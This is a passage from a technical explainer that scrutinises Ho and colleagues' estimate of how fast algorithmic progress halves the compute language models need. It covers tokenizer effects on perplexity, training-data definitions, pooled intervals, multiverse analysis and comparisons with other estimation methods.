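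The preferred model adjusts for differences in difficulty by giving each benchmark its own constants A and B, which statisticians call fixed effects. A benchmark that is always harder gets higher constants, so the time trends depend on comparisons between models on the same benchmark. In the conference version, the parameter constants were almost identical across benchmarks. The data term was about 21% higher on Penn Treebank and 18% higher on WikiText-2 than on WikiText-103, although the 90% intervals for both differences just include zero. For the smallest model and dataset at the reference date, these differences add 0.46 and 0.39 to the predicted loss.

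Fixed effects also discard some useful information. Many early models trained only on a benchmark's own training set, so all such models on Penn Treebank have the same dataset size. Comparing them with models trained on WikiText-103's much larger training set could help show how data lowers loss, but the benchmark constants absorb that difference. The estimate of the data exponent therefore relies on models with additional training text, which are mostly newer, so the effect of data is harder to separate from the effect of publication date.

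### Separate constants, progress rates or exponents

Benchmark-specific constants still leave a single halving time for all three benchmarks. An equation can also let progress rates or scaling exponents differ. The table shows the best cross-validation scores in the conference version:

| Model | What differs between benchmarks | Coefficients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 6 | 0.0476 |
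| 7 (preferred) | Constants | 10 | 0.0468 |
| 6 | Progress rates | 10 | 0.0452 |
| 10 | Constants and progress rates | 14 | 0.0422 |
| 11 | Constants, progress rates and exponents | 18 | 0.0440 |

Giving each benchmark its own constant in model 1 barely improves the model's predictions, so the main reason to do it is that benchmarks obviously differ. Most of the other score differences are also small compared with the noise.

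Letting the progress rate vary by benchmark directly changes the halving time. For example, if all progress comes from the data term and β_data is 0.030 on every benchmark, a benchmark with a β_year of 0.030 has a halving time of 8.3 months, and one with a β_year of 0.050 has a halving time of 5.0 months. Letting β_data vary by benchmark as well can cancel this difference. If β_data is also 0.050 on the second benchmark, its halving time is 8.3 months too, because the faster fall in loss is equivalent to the same proportional increase in data.

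Progress might really differ between benchmarks. For instance, Penn Treebank's tiny training set favors methods that prevent a model from memorizing its data, while WikiText's long articles favor methods that can use distant context. But the benchmarks also cover different years and are used to test different kinds of models. A faster rate on WikiText-103 could mean that progress sped up after 2016, not that methods improved more for Wikipedia text. A large gap between WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 would be especially hard to interpret because they have the same test articles.

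Fixed effects remove only differences that stay constant, so they can't correct for gradual changes in how researchers split or process a benchmark's text.

### How the tokenizer changes the score

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model predicts. Early models usually predicted whole words, while most modern ones predict sub-words, which can be common words or fragments of rarer ones. Loss is an average per token, so its value depends on how many tokens the text is split into.

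Take the text "The tokenizer failed", and suppose three models each give the whole text a probability of e^(−12), or about 6 in a million. Their total loss is 12 in every case, but their scores look very different:

| Tokens | Number | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The / tokenizer / failed | 3 | 4.0 | 55 |
| The / token / izer / failed | 4 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Single characters, including spaces | 20 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

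The three models predict the text equally well. But if loss falls roughly as C^(−1/20), a drop from 4.0 to 3.0 corresponds to about 300 times as much compute, so an analyst who ignored the change of tokenizer would wrongly record a 300-fold efficiency gain. This example exaggerates the problem, because real sub-word tokenizers leave most common words whole.

The same problem can arise within one benchmark. *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) reports WikiText-103 perplexities of 41.8 for an LSTM with a vocabulary of 267,735 and 40.6 for a transformer with a sub-word vocabulary of 28,439. If the transformer's score is per sub-word and its tokenizer produces 10% more tokens than there are words, its perplexity per word would be about 59, well above the LSTM's 41.8.

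Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching to sub-words lowered perplexity by about 30%. It comes from *Language Models with Transformers* (2019), in which Wang, Li and Smola gave an existing LSTM design the sub-word vocabularies of two early transformers, BERT and GPT. The original perplexity, averaged over Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, was about 57.9. It fell by 17.8 points (31%) with BERT's vocabulary and 10.6 points (18%) with GPT's.

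Much of this improvement may be only a change of unit. A fall in perplexity from 57.9 to 40.1 means the loss per token fell from about 4.06 to 3.69. A tokenizer that split the same text into 10% more pieces would produce this fall even if the model's predictions had not improved. Ho and colleagues expect the move to sub-words to appear as a one-time drop in perplexity from around the time of GPT, which could exaggerate progress. A 30% drop equals more than three years of progress at their estimated rate, but it would affect only the models that switched.

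### The vocabulary adjustment

To test whether tokenizers distort the halving time, Ho and colleagues added a term to the preferred model:

L = γ ln V + (parameter term) + (data term).

V is the vocabulary size and γ is a fitted coefficient. The logarithm is a natural choice because an untrained model that assigns equal probability to every token has a loss of ln V, which corresponds to γ = 1. A trained model rules out most of the vocabulary at each step, so γ should be much smaller than 1.

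| Version | Without the vocabulary term | With the vocabulary term |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, 95% intervals | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) |
| Conference version, 90% intervals | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) | 5.5 months (2.6 to 11.8) |

The equation with the vocabulary term predicts left-out losses about as well as the preferred model. Ho and colleagues take these results as some evidence that tokenizers do not substantially change their main finding. The medians are close, but at the fast end of the conference interval the yearly efficiency gain rises from about 12-fold to 25-fold.

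This is a weak test because vocabulary size hardly varies within each benchmark. Ho and colleagues give typical sizes of about 10,000 for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 (the original vocabulary is 33,278) and 268,000 for WikiText-103, and most models on each benchmark have a vocabulary close to the typical size. With γ = 0.1, the new term would add 0.92, 1.00 and 1.25 to the loss on the three benchmarks. It would therefore act mainly as another benchmark constant, and the preferred model already has two of these for each benchmark.

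If every model had its benchmark's typical vocabulary, the new equation would be a special case of the equation with a separate irreducible loss for each benchmark. That equation gave a halving time of 5.4 months in the conference version, almost the same as the 5.5 months here. The two checks are largely the same, so they don't count as independent evidence.

The γ ln V term also has the wrong form for a change of unit, because it adds the same amount to every loss. Splitting a text into 10% more tokens divides the loss per token by 1.1, so the change is proportional to the loss. The same change of tokenizer could reduce one loss from 5.0 to 4.5 and another from 3.0 to 2.7, but no single value of γ would account for both reductions.

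Within a benchmark, the effect of tokenizers shows up only in the minority of language models with unusual vocabularies. Many of these are probably newer sub-word models, so the effect of vocabulary is also hard to separate from that of publication date. Refitting the preferred statistical model to only the results that use each benchmark's standard vocabulary would be a more direct test, as long as enough recent language models remained.

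### Scoring by word or byte

Analysts can avoid the change of unit by dividing the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. As *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts it, the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. Two common conversions are

perplexity per word = exp(loss per token × tokens/words)

bits per byte = (loss per token/ln 2) × tokens/bytes.

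Computers store text in bytes, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. In the example above, the word and sub-word models both have a perplexity of 55 per word and about 0.87 bits per byte, as they should.

Normalizing by bytes is now common. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare different tokenizers on validation texts that include WikiText-103. For the older models behind the halving-time estimate, however, the conversion requires the number of tokens each tokenizer produced on the test text, and papers often omit such details. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes most research as insufficiently documented in this respect and recommends that authors publish their evaluation code.

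Dividing by words or bytes doesn't correct for the unknown-word token, since a sub-word model may have to spell out a rare name that a word-level model can label as unknown. *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) states that perplexity per word reduces but doesn't eliminate the bias from different tokenizers.

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that bits per byte is not completely neutral either. They calculated the score of untrained models that give all tokens the same probability. A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the best score came from a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two existing tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

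Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can have all three of these properties: only the true distribution gets the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models get the same score. Bits per byte has the first two, which are probably the ones that matter for a halving time, because the aim is to compare how well finished models predict a text. If a better tokenizer helps a model reach the same bits per byte with less compute, that is a real efficiency gain at predicting text, unlike a lower perplexity that comes from counting more tokens.

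A tokenizer that improves a model's bits per byte may not make the model more useful. Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed models that shared one network design and were trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte with its performance on four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to −0.30, so models with lower bits per byte did at most slightly better on the tests.

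The tokenizer also affects how analysts measure training data. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) points out that the usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter assumes a fixed tokenizer, and proposes about 60 bytes per parameter for English instead. In the halving-time equation, the tokenizer's effect on the token count matters much less than its effect on loss. With β_data at 0.030, counting 20% more tokens in the same dataset lowers the predicted data term by only about 0.5%.

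### Other differences in evaluation

Several other choices can change a model's perplexity by as much as one to four years of estimated progress. Ho and colleagues give these examples:

| Difference | Change in perplexity | Possible effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data | 32% lower in one model | Progress looks faster if newer models do this more |
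| Undoing artifacts in the WikiText-103 text | About 10% lower | Mostly noise, unless it became more common |
| Moving the evaluation window in larger steps | About 10% higher | Progress looks slower if newer models do this more |

The first row comes from a reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, whose WikiText perplexity fell from 8.27 to 5.59 with the same amount of training data. Some of this drop is real progress, since the halving time includes gains from better data. But adding Wikipedia helps more on a Wikipedia benchmark than on most other texts.

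The artifacts in the second row come from the way WikiText separates words and numbers. For example, 8,600 appears as "8 @,@ 600", which is unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary web pages. The third row concerns the fixed-length window of text that a model reads during evaluation. If the window moves forward in large steps, many tokens fall near its start, where the model has little earlier text to use. Evaluators often use larger steps for large models to save computation.

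Longer context windows may have had a bigger effect. Context length is the number of preceding tokens a model can use, and more context usually makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues combined two published relationships between context length and loss with rough figures for how context lengths grew over time. They found that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

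Whether to subtract the gains from longer contexts depends on what the halving time should measure. Better algorithms made long contexts practical, so at least part of the gains is real progress. But if a newer model scores better only because evaluators gave it more of each article as context, its training may be no more efficient. If the measured progress includes these gains, removing all of them lowers the efficiency growth rate by 10% to 60%, which lengthens a halving time of 6.1 months to between 6.8 and 15 months. Ho and colleagues did not control for context length, so this range is only a rough guide, but the change is much larger than the one from the vocabulary adjustment.

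They did test one difference in training, sorting the models by whether their training data included the benchmark's training set, its test set or both. About 2% of the models were trained on neither, about 85% on only the training set, and the rest on both. A model trained on the test set may have partly memorized it, which would make its loss misleadingly low.

Refitting the preferred model to the remaining 85% gave a median halving time of 5.7 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. The median is close to the main estimate of 6.1 months, so exposure to the test set doesn't seem to explain the measured progress. But the fast end of the interval corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of about 130-fold, compared with 12-fold in the main analysis, and the interval for the growth rate is more than twice as wide. Removing 15% of a sample at random would normally widen an interval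 by less than a tenth, so the precision of the main estimate may depend on a fairly small number of models.

This test also doesn't separate models trained only on the benchmark's small training set from models trained on a much larger collection that contains it, and the 85% includes both.

### What counts as training data

The definition of training data, D, has the largest effect of all these choices. D is difficult to define because many models go through the same text several times. Each complete pass is called an epoch. The LSTM experiments in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* allowed up to 64 epochs, and some papers in the halving-time dataset report between 100 and 1,000.

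Ho and colleagues considered three definitions:

- **Dataset size** counts each token once, however many times the model trains on it. This is the definition in the preferred model, and it includes both pre-training data and any data for later fine-tuning.
- **Tokens seen** multiplies dataset size by the number of epochs.
- **Tokens seen with diminishing returns** also counts repeated text, but gives less weight to later passes. Earlier research by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues had found that the benefit of repetition drops considerably after about four epochs.

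For a model that trains on Penn Treebank for 64 epochs, D is 0.93 million tokens under the first definition and 59 million under the second. A crude version of the third, counting only the first four passes, would give 3.7 million.

Many papers don't report the number of epochs. Where possible, Ho and colleagues calculated it from other details:

epochs = (context length × batch size × training steps)/dataset size.

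Batch size is the number of text sequences the model processes in each training step. With sequences of 1,000 tokens, 100 sequences per step and 10,000 steps, a model trains on a billion tokens. If its dataset contains 100 million tokens, that is 10 epochs.

For about 100 models in the conference version, even this was impossible. Ho and colleagues either left these models out or assumed that each had trained for one epoch. Filling in a missing value in this way is called imputation. The table gives medians and 95% intervals in months:

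| Definition of D | Models with unknown epochs | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Included (epochs not needed) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.6 to 14.8) |
| Tokens seen | Left out | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| Tokens seen | One epoch assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | Left out | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
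| Tokens seen, diminishing returns | One epoch assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

In the conference version, the median halving times range from 1.7 to 6.1 months, which correspond to efficiency gains of 130-fold and 4-fold per year. Ho and colleagues concluded in the preprint that their results were robust to the definition of training data. They were more cautious in the conference version, where they described the estimates as overlapping but "highly noisy".

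The least stable estimate is the one based on tokens seen, assuming one epoch. Its median fell from 9.1 to 1.7 months after Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data, while the main estimate fell only from 8.4 to 6.1 months. The new interval has a negative lower end because efficiency got worse over time in some resamples. They conclude that this version shows no statistically significant improvement in efficiency, and suggest that assuming one epoch may be a poor choice when counting tokens seen.

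The assumption could cause trouble if, for example, two similar models both train on Penn Treebank for 64 epochs but only one paper reports this. The first model gets a D of 59 million tokens and the second gets 0.93 million, although their losses are about the same, so 64 times as much training text appears to make no difference. Errors like this push β_data towards zero, which makes the halving time short and unstable. With diminishing returns to repeated epochs, the two values of D would be much closer, which may be why that version stayed near the main estimate. Still, the same assumption gave unremarkable results in the preprint, so it can't be the only cause.

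Leaving out the models with unknown epochs avoids the imputation, but it changes the sample as well as the definition, and either change could explain the short halving times of 3.0 and 3.4 months. Fitting the dataset-size version to the same smaller sample would separate the two effects, but neither version of the paper reports this comparison.

Counting epochs could plausibly make progress look faster by itself. Between an old model trained on Penn Treebank for 64 epochs and a new one trained once on 10 billion tokens, dataset size grew about 11,000-fold, but tokens seen grew only about 170-fold. Smaller growth in data explains less of the fall in loss, so the regression attributes more of the fall to the time trend. The coefficients in the conference version fit this pattern. Under the tokens-seen definition without imputation, β_year is 0.070 instead of 0.038, and β_data is 0.018 instead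 of 0.030. Taken literally, these values mean that data efficiency grew about 49-fold a year while parameter efficiency fell by about 40% a year, which is hard to believe.

Ho and colleagues chose dataset size mainly for simplicity. They also object that counting tokens seen gives the hundredth pass through a text the same value as the first, so models trained for hundreds of epochs appear to have far more useful data than they do. They consider the definition with diminishing returns a feasible alternative.

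Dataset size is also an imperfect measure, because training compute depends on the number of tokens seen. Suppose an old method needs 64 epochs on a million tokens, and a new method reaches the same loss with a model of the same size after 128 epochs on half a million. Both process 64 million tokens and so use the same compute, but with D as dataset size, the formula would count the new method as having halved the compute requirement. The definition with diminishing returns would describe the loss more realistically, but analysts would still need the number of tokens seen to calculate the compute.

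The difference in predictive accuracy is also too small to favour either definition. In the conference version, the best cross-validation score is 0.0456 for an equation that counts epochs, assuming one epoch where the number is unknown, and 0.0468 for the preferred model.

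## Combining many specifications into one interval

The 5-to-14-month interval comes from one equation, while the 2-to-22-month interval combines results from many. They also use different data and confidence levels, so the difference between them has several causes.

### From 5–14 months to 2–22 months

In their March 2024 preprint, Ho and colleagues reported both a single-model estimate and a pooled one. Their preferred model gave a median halving time of 8.4 months and a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which became the headline "5 to 14 months". For the pooled estimate, they combined the bootstrap halving times from the ten specifications with the best cross-validation scores and took percentiles of the combined set. This gave a median of 7.8 months and a 95% interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, but they left this estimate out of the abstract.

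For the conference version, Ho and colleagues rechecked the data, fixed the errors they found and changed the pooling rule. The preferred model's median fell to 6.1 months and the pooled median to 7.5 months. This time they used the pooled estimate in the abstract, so the headline figure stayed at "approximately 8 months". The preferred model alone would have given about 6.

The table breaks the change between the two headline intervals into steps:

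| Step | Interval in months | Slow end ÷ fast end | Efficiency gain in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model in the preprint, 95% | 4.5 to 14.3 | 3.2 | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| Correct the data | 2.4 to 14.8 | 6.2 | 1.8× to 32× |
| Pool many equations | 0.9 to 24.6 | 27 | 1.4× to 10,000× |
| Lower the confidence level to 90% | 1.7 to 22.5 | 13 | 1.4× to 130× |

Pooling had the largest effect, more than quadrupling the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end. Correcting the data roughly doubled that ratio, and lowering the confidence level halved it. Pooling had a similar effect on the original data, raising the ratio from 3.2 to 12, so the preprint's pooled interval was almost as wide by this measure as the later headline interval. Much of the apparent loss of precision came from moving a pooled estimate into the abstract.

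The pooled interval changed because both the data and the pooling rule were new. Ho and colleagues don't report the new rule's result on the old data, so the two effects can't be separated exactly. The preferred model's equation stayed the same, so its interval helps show the effect of the new data. The slow end of its 95% interval hardly moved, from 14.3 to 14.8 months, while the slow end of the pooled interval moved from 17.6 to 24.6 months. Most of the change in the pooled interval's slow end therefore probably came from the new pooling rule. The fast end moved a long way in both intervals, from 4.5 to 2.4 months for the preferred model and from 1.5 to 0.9 months for the pooled interval, so the data corrections probably mattered more there.

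The old rule selected the ten best pairs of an equation and a penalty strength, so the same equation could appear several times with different penalties. The preprint's scores imply that only five of the 15 main equations appeared in the top ten. Model 10 appeared three times, and model 7, the preferred model, appeared two or three times. The new rule counts each equation once, using the penalty that gives it the best score, and leaves out model 14. Ho and colleagues made the change to better represent the differences between equations. It brought in several equations with somewhat worse scores, but the old selection was not very meaningful either, because the ten best scores in the preprint were within 0.0008 of each other, much less than the likely noise in the scores.

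The code also had a bug, which Parker Whitfill found. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that the bug "didn't change the numbers very much" but gives no revised figures. He attributes the wider interval to the updated data, but this is only part of the explanation, since the same data gave the preferred model a 95% interval of just 2.4 to 14.8 months.

### Conflicting labels in the published results

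Ho and colleagues' conference paper calls the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval in the main results but a 90% interval in an appendix. The 90% label matches the abstract and is almost certainly correct. A footnote in another appendix gives a pooled interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months next to the preferred model's 95% interval. This wider range appears to be the pooled 95% interval, and the same pool can't have two different ones.

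The wrong label also appears in a later table by Epoch AI, which gives yearly gains of 1.5× to 64× as a 95% interval. Those figures come from halving times rounded to 2 to 22 months. Without rounding, the upper end is about 130× for the 90% interval and about 10,000× for the 95% interval.

A chart legend in the conference paper swaps the two medians, giving 6.1 months for the pooled estimate and 7.5 months for model 7. The values in the text are correct. The difference between the medians has a large effect on long extrapolations. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months multiplies efficiency by about 22,000, the figure in the paper, while 6.1 months multiplies it by about 210,000.

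Readers can find either interval. In May 2026, the summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website still gave 5 to 14 months.

### Changing one choice at a time

The pooled interval covers different scaling equations but leaves out most of the other choices an analyst makes. For example, every equation in the pool measures training data by dataset size, and none includes an irreducible loss or a vocabulary term. Ho and colleagues tested these choices separately, changing one at a time in the preferred model.

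The table summarizes the results, with efficiency gains per year in brackets after the medians. The intervals are from the conference version, and their confidence levels differ because Ho and colleagues report only 95% intervals for the training-data definitions.

| Change to the preferred model | Preprint median | Conference median | Interval in months | Interval as a yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
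| None | 8.4 (2.7×) | 6.1 (3.9×) | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 2.1× to 12× |
| Add an irreducible loss | 8.8 (2.6×) | 5.4 (4.7×) | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) | 2.2× to 32× |
| Add a vocabulary term | 8.0 (2.8×) | 5.5 (4.5×) | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) | 2.0× to 25× |
| Keep all models from each paper, with correlation | 8.1 (2.8×) | 4.5 (6.3×) | 1.5 to 9.9 (90%) | 2.3× to 256× |
| Keep only models trained on the benchmark's training set but not its test set | Not reported | 5.7 (4.3×) | 1.7 to 12.6 (90%) | 1.9× to 130× |
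| Count tokens seen, leave out unknown epochs | 3.5 (11×) | 3.0 (16×) | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) | 1.5× to 10,000× |
| Count tokens seen, assume one epoch | 9.1 (2.5×) | 1.7 (130×) | −7.3 to 20.2 (95%) | Includes falling efficiency |
| Diminishing returns, leave out unknown epochs | 5.7 (4.3×) | 3.4 (12×) | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) | 2.1× to 10,000× |
| Diminishing returns, assume one epoch | 9.2 (2.5×) | 5.8 (4.2×) | 2.4 to 16.4 (95%) | 1.7× to 32× |
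| Use only non-transformers | 8.8 (2.6×) | Not reported | −11.7 to 8.0 (90%) | Includes falling efficiency |

All eight changes with a median shortened the halving time in the conference version, whereas in the preprint four shortened it and four lengthened it. These changes are far from independent, since four of them redefine the training data, and the irreducible loss and the vocabulary term are almost the same adjustment. Their agreement in the conference version is therefore less surprising than it would be for eight independent changes. If independent changes were equally likely to move the median in either direction, the probability of all eight moving it the same way would be 1 in 128.

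Five of the eight conference medians are between 4.5 and 5.8 months, fairly close to the main estimate. The other three are between 1.7 and 3.4 months, and all come from new definitions of training data. The definition of training data is therefore the most influential choice in the table, but the pooled interval does not account for it.

The pooled median of 7.5 months is longer than the preferred model's median and all eight others. The adjustments in the table therefore suggest faster progress than the preferred model, while the other equations, taken together, suggest slower progress. Ho and colleagues don't report halving times for models that change both the equation and the definition of training data, so it is unclear how the two effects would combine. They might cancel out, or one might disappear.

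### Running all the combinations

Psychologists have developed two closely related methods for this problem. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers must decide which observations to exclude from the raw data and how to code and transform the rest. Each set of reasonable decisions produces a different dataset, which can give a different result. A multiverse analysis runs the same analysis on all of these datasets. In an example about the effect of fertility on religious and political attitudes, Steegen and colleagues show that relying on a single dataset can be misleading.

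Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, apply the idea to analytical decisions in general, including the choice of statistical model. They say these decisions add variation that standard errors leave out, and probably bias results towards the story the researchers want to tell. Their method uses only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant.

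For the halving time, an analyst could begin by listing the choices from the earlier sections:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling equation | The 15 main equations except model 14 | 14 |
| Training data | Dataset size, tokens seen, or tokens seen with diminishing returns | 3 |
| Models with unknown epochs | Include or leave out | 2 |
| Extra loss term | None, irreducible loss, or vocabulary size | 3 |
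| Models from the same paper | At most three, or all with correlation | 2 |
| Models trained on the test set | Include or leave out | 2 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 1,008 combinations. Changing one choice at a time covers only 21 of them: the preferred model and 20 versions that each differ from it in one respect. The analysis would then continue as follows:

1. Remove combinations that make no sense or duplicate each other.
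2. Fit the remaining combinations and record the efficiency growth rate for each one.
3. Sort the growth rates from lowest to highest and plot them as a curve.
4. Under each point on the curve, mark the options that produced it.
5. Look for options that occur mostly at one end.

If nearly all the fastest results counted tokens seen, for example, the marks for that option would cluster under the fast end of the curve. The marks for an option with no influence would be spread evenly. The analyst could also measure a choice's influence by switching only that choice in every combination of the other choices and averaging the change in the growth rate.

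A hundred bootstrap resamples for every combination would require about 100,000 fits, which is reasonable for equations with 10 to 20 coefficients and a few hundred data points. Ho and colleagues must already have run close to 20,000 fits to cross-validate around 90 specifications by leaving out one model at a time.

The main advantage over changing one choice at a time is that the analysis can detect interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, adding an irreducible loss shortens the median by 0.7 months, and adding a vocabulary term shortens it by 0.6 months. Using both would probably change the result little more than using one, rather than by the full 1.3 months, because both terms mostly act as an extra constant for each benchmark.

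Running the full set of combinations would also separate effects that the published tests mix together. For example, using dataset size with the smaller sample would show how much of the drop from 6.1 to 3.0 months came from losing about 100 models and how much came from counting tokens seen.

The result still depends on which options the analyst includes. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, observe that researchers can often defend such choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or omit specifications selectively, and recommends crowdsourcing as a more objective way to build the analysis. Including the compute-only equation, for example, would add many very short halving times.

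The share of specifications below a given halving time is also a poor estimate of the probability that the true value is below it. If 900 of the 1,008 combinations gave a halving time below 8 months, this would not mean a 90% probability that the true value is below 8 months, because all the combinations use essentially the same language models and recorded perplexities, and some options are more plausible than others.

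Simonsohn and colleagues also test all the specifications together. In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility*, researchers studied whether birth order affects how readily people return favours, and about 10% of their specifications gave a statistically significant effect. To test whether chance alone could explain this, they shuffled the birth-order data to make 500 datasets with no real effect. They then ran all the specifications on each dataset and compared the results with the original curve.

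An analyst could shuffle the publication dates of language models in the same way, but newer models tend to be larger, and shuffling would remove this pattern along with any real progress. The effects of date and scale would then be much easier to separate than in the real data, so the test would underestimate how often such results arise by chance. Shuffling dates only among models of similar size would be fairer. Even then, the test would only show whether there was any progress, which few people doubt, and wouldn't measure the halving time.

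### Weighting the specifications

Combining many results into one interval requires a weight for each specification. Using only the preferred model gives it a weight of 100%, which makes the estimate easy to interpret but leaves out uncertainty about which equation is right. The conference version of the pooled estimate instead weights each equation equally.

Weighting every equation equally favors ideas for which the analyst includes more variants. Five of the 14 equations let the rate of progress differ between benchmarks, so this idea gets 36% of the weight. If Ho and colleagues had included three more variants of it, its share would have risen to 47% without any new evidence.

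The equations also don't all estimate the same quantity. Model 10 gives a separate halving time for each benchmark, and model 13 gives one for transformers and another for other models. Before pooling such results, an analyst has to either average them, which hides some of the differences, or keep them as separate draws, which makes the pool wider.

Another approach is to give more weight to equations that predict left-out losses better. If prediction errors are roughly normal, a standard rule makes each weight proportional to

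s^(−n/2),

where s is the equation's cross-validation score and n is the number of language models. With 200 language models, a score that is just 1% lower multiplies the weight by about 2.7. The next table applies this rule to the published scores for the same 14 equations. The first two columns of score-based weights use each equation's best penalty, and the last uses a penalty of δ = 0.005 for all of them.

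| Equation | Equal weights | Preprint scores | Conference scores | Conference scores, δ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 7 (preferred) | 7% | 22% | 0.003% | 0.4% |
| Model 10 | 7% | 25% | 96% | 0.9% |
| Model 13 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| Model 15 | 7% | 19% | 0.01% | 2% |

These weights are too unstable to be useful. Correcting the data would have cut the preferred model's weight from 22% to almost nothing. Changing the penalty would then have cut model 10's weight from 96% to less than 1%. Under this rule, small differences between scores count as strong evidence, although much of the difference is probably noise.

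A gentler rule could make each weight proportional to 1/s. On the conference scores, all the weights would then lie between 6.5% and 7.8%, almost the same as equal weighting. The data therefore don't determine how much weight each equation should have. An equation can also predict loss well and still give the wrong halving time.

Equal weighting is probably the best of these options for a rough summary, as long as readers can also see the result for each equation. Ho and colleagues chart these results, so readers can check whether a few equations account for most of the interval's width.

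### Why a pooled interval has no coverage guarantee

The guarantee behind an ordinary confidence interval depends on its equation being correct. A pooled interval has no such guarantee, because its equations contradict each other. Its 90% label only means 90% of the pooled bootstrap results lie inside it.

The width of the pool comes from two sources. If equation k has weight w_k, and its bootstrap growth rates have average g_k and standard deviation σ_k, the variance of the pool is

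Σ w_k σ_k² + Σ w_k (g_k − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the weighted average of all the growth rates. The first part is sampling variation within each equation, and the second is disagreement between equations. Suppose that two equations have equal weight and average growth rates of 1.0 and 1.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. The first part is 0.09 and the second is 0.04, so the pool has a standard deviation of √0.13, or 0.36.

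More data reduces the uncertainty within each equation's estimate but may not reduce the disagreement between equations. With a huge dataset, the pooled interval could therefore depend almost entirely on which equations the analyst chose and what weights they assigned.

The pooled 90% interval could contain the true value more or less than 90% of the time. If all the equations are centred near the right answer but some are very noisy, the interval is wider than necessary and contains the true value more than 90% of the time. If the correct equation is unusual, the interval can contain the true value less often. With 14 equally weighted equations, each supplies about 7% of the results. The interval cuts off the slowest 5%, and all of these could come from one equation that gives much slower progress than the rest. The interval would then exclude 70% of that equation's results. If that equation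 were correct, the pooled interval would probably miss the true halving time, while the equation's own interval would usually contain it.

The ends of a pooled interval can therefore depend heavily on one or two equations. Repeating the pooling, leaving out one equation at a time, would show whether they do. For example, if removing one equation moved the fast end from 1.7 to 3 months, the highest yearly gain in the interval would fall from about 130× to 16×.

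An analyst can read the 2-to-22-month range as a 90% probability interval only if the weights reflect how likely each equation is to be correct, and if the analyst accepts that each equation's bootstrap results reasonably describe the remaining uncertainty. Equal weights meet the first condition only if the analyst considers all the equations equally likely and an equation outside the list very unlikely.

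## Checking the result against other estimation methods

Calculating a halving time from the preferred model requires dividing by a small, uncertain exponent. Some researchers have avoided the exponent by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Others have measured the effect of compute within one family of models. Central estimates of the halving time from these studies range from about 2 to 17 months.

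### Following one performance level over time

The direct method has four steps:

1. Choose a level of performance, such as 70% accuracy on a test.
2. Find the first model that reached it.
3. Find later models that reached it with less training compute than any model before them.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date.

Suppose the first model used 10^22 FLOP, another used 4 × 10^21 a year later, and a third used 10^21 a year after that. The line fitted to the natural logarithms of these values falls by 1.15 per year, which is a halving time of 7.2 months.

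The answer can depend heavily on the chosen level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test:

| Accuracy | Halving time | Efficiency gain in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7× |
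| 88% | 0.67 months | 250,000× |

Early methods can reach an easy level with a moderate amount of compute, which limits how much newer methods can save. Extra compute hardly helps an early method that is near its best possible accuracy. If its accuracy levels off at 80%, it needs an enormous amount of compute to reach 79% and can never reach 81%. Very few models reach the hardest levels, and they are all recent, so the line is also fitted to a short period. The estimates up to 80% accuracy are fairly close together, and most of the tenfold variation comes from the last row.

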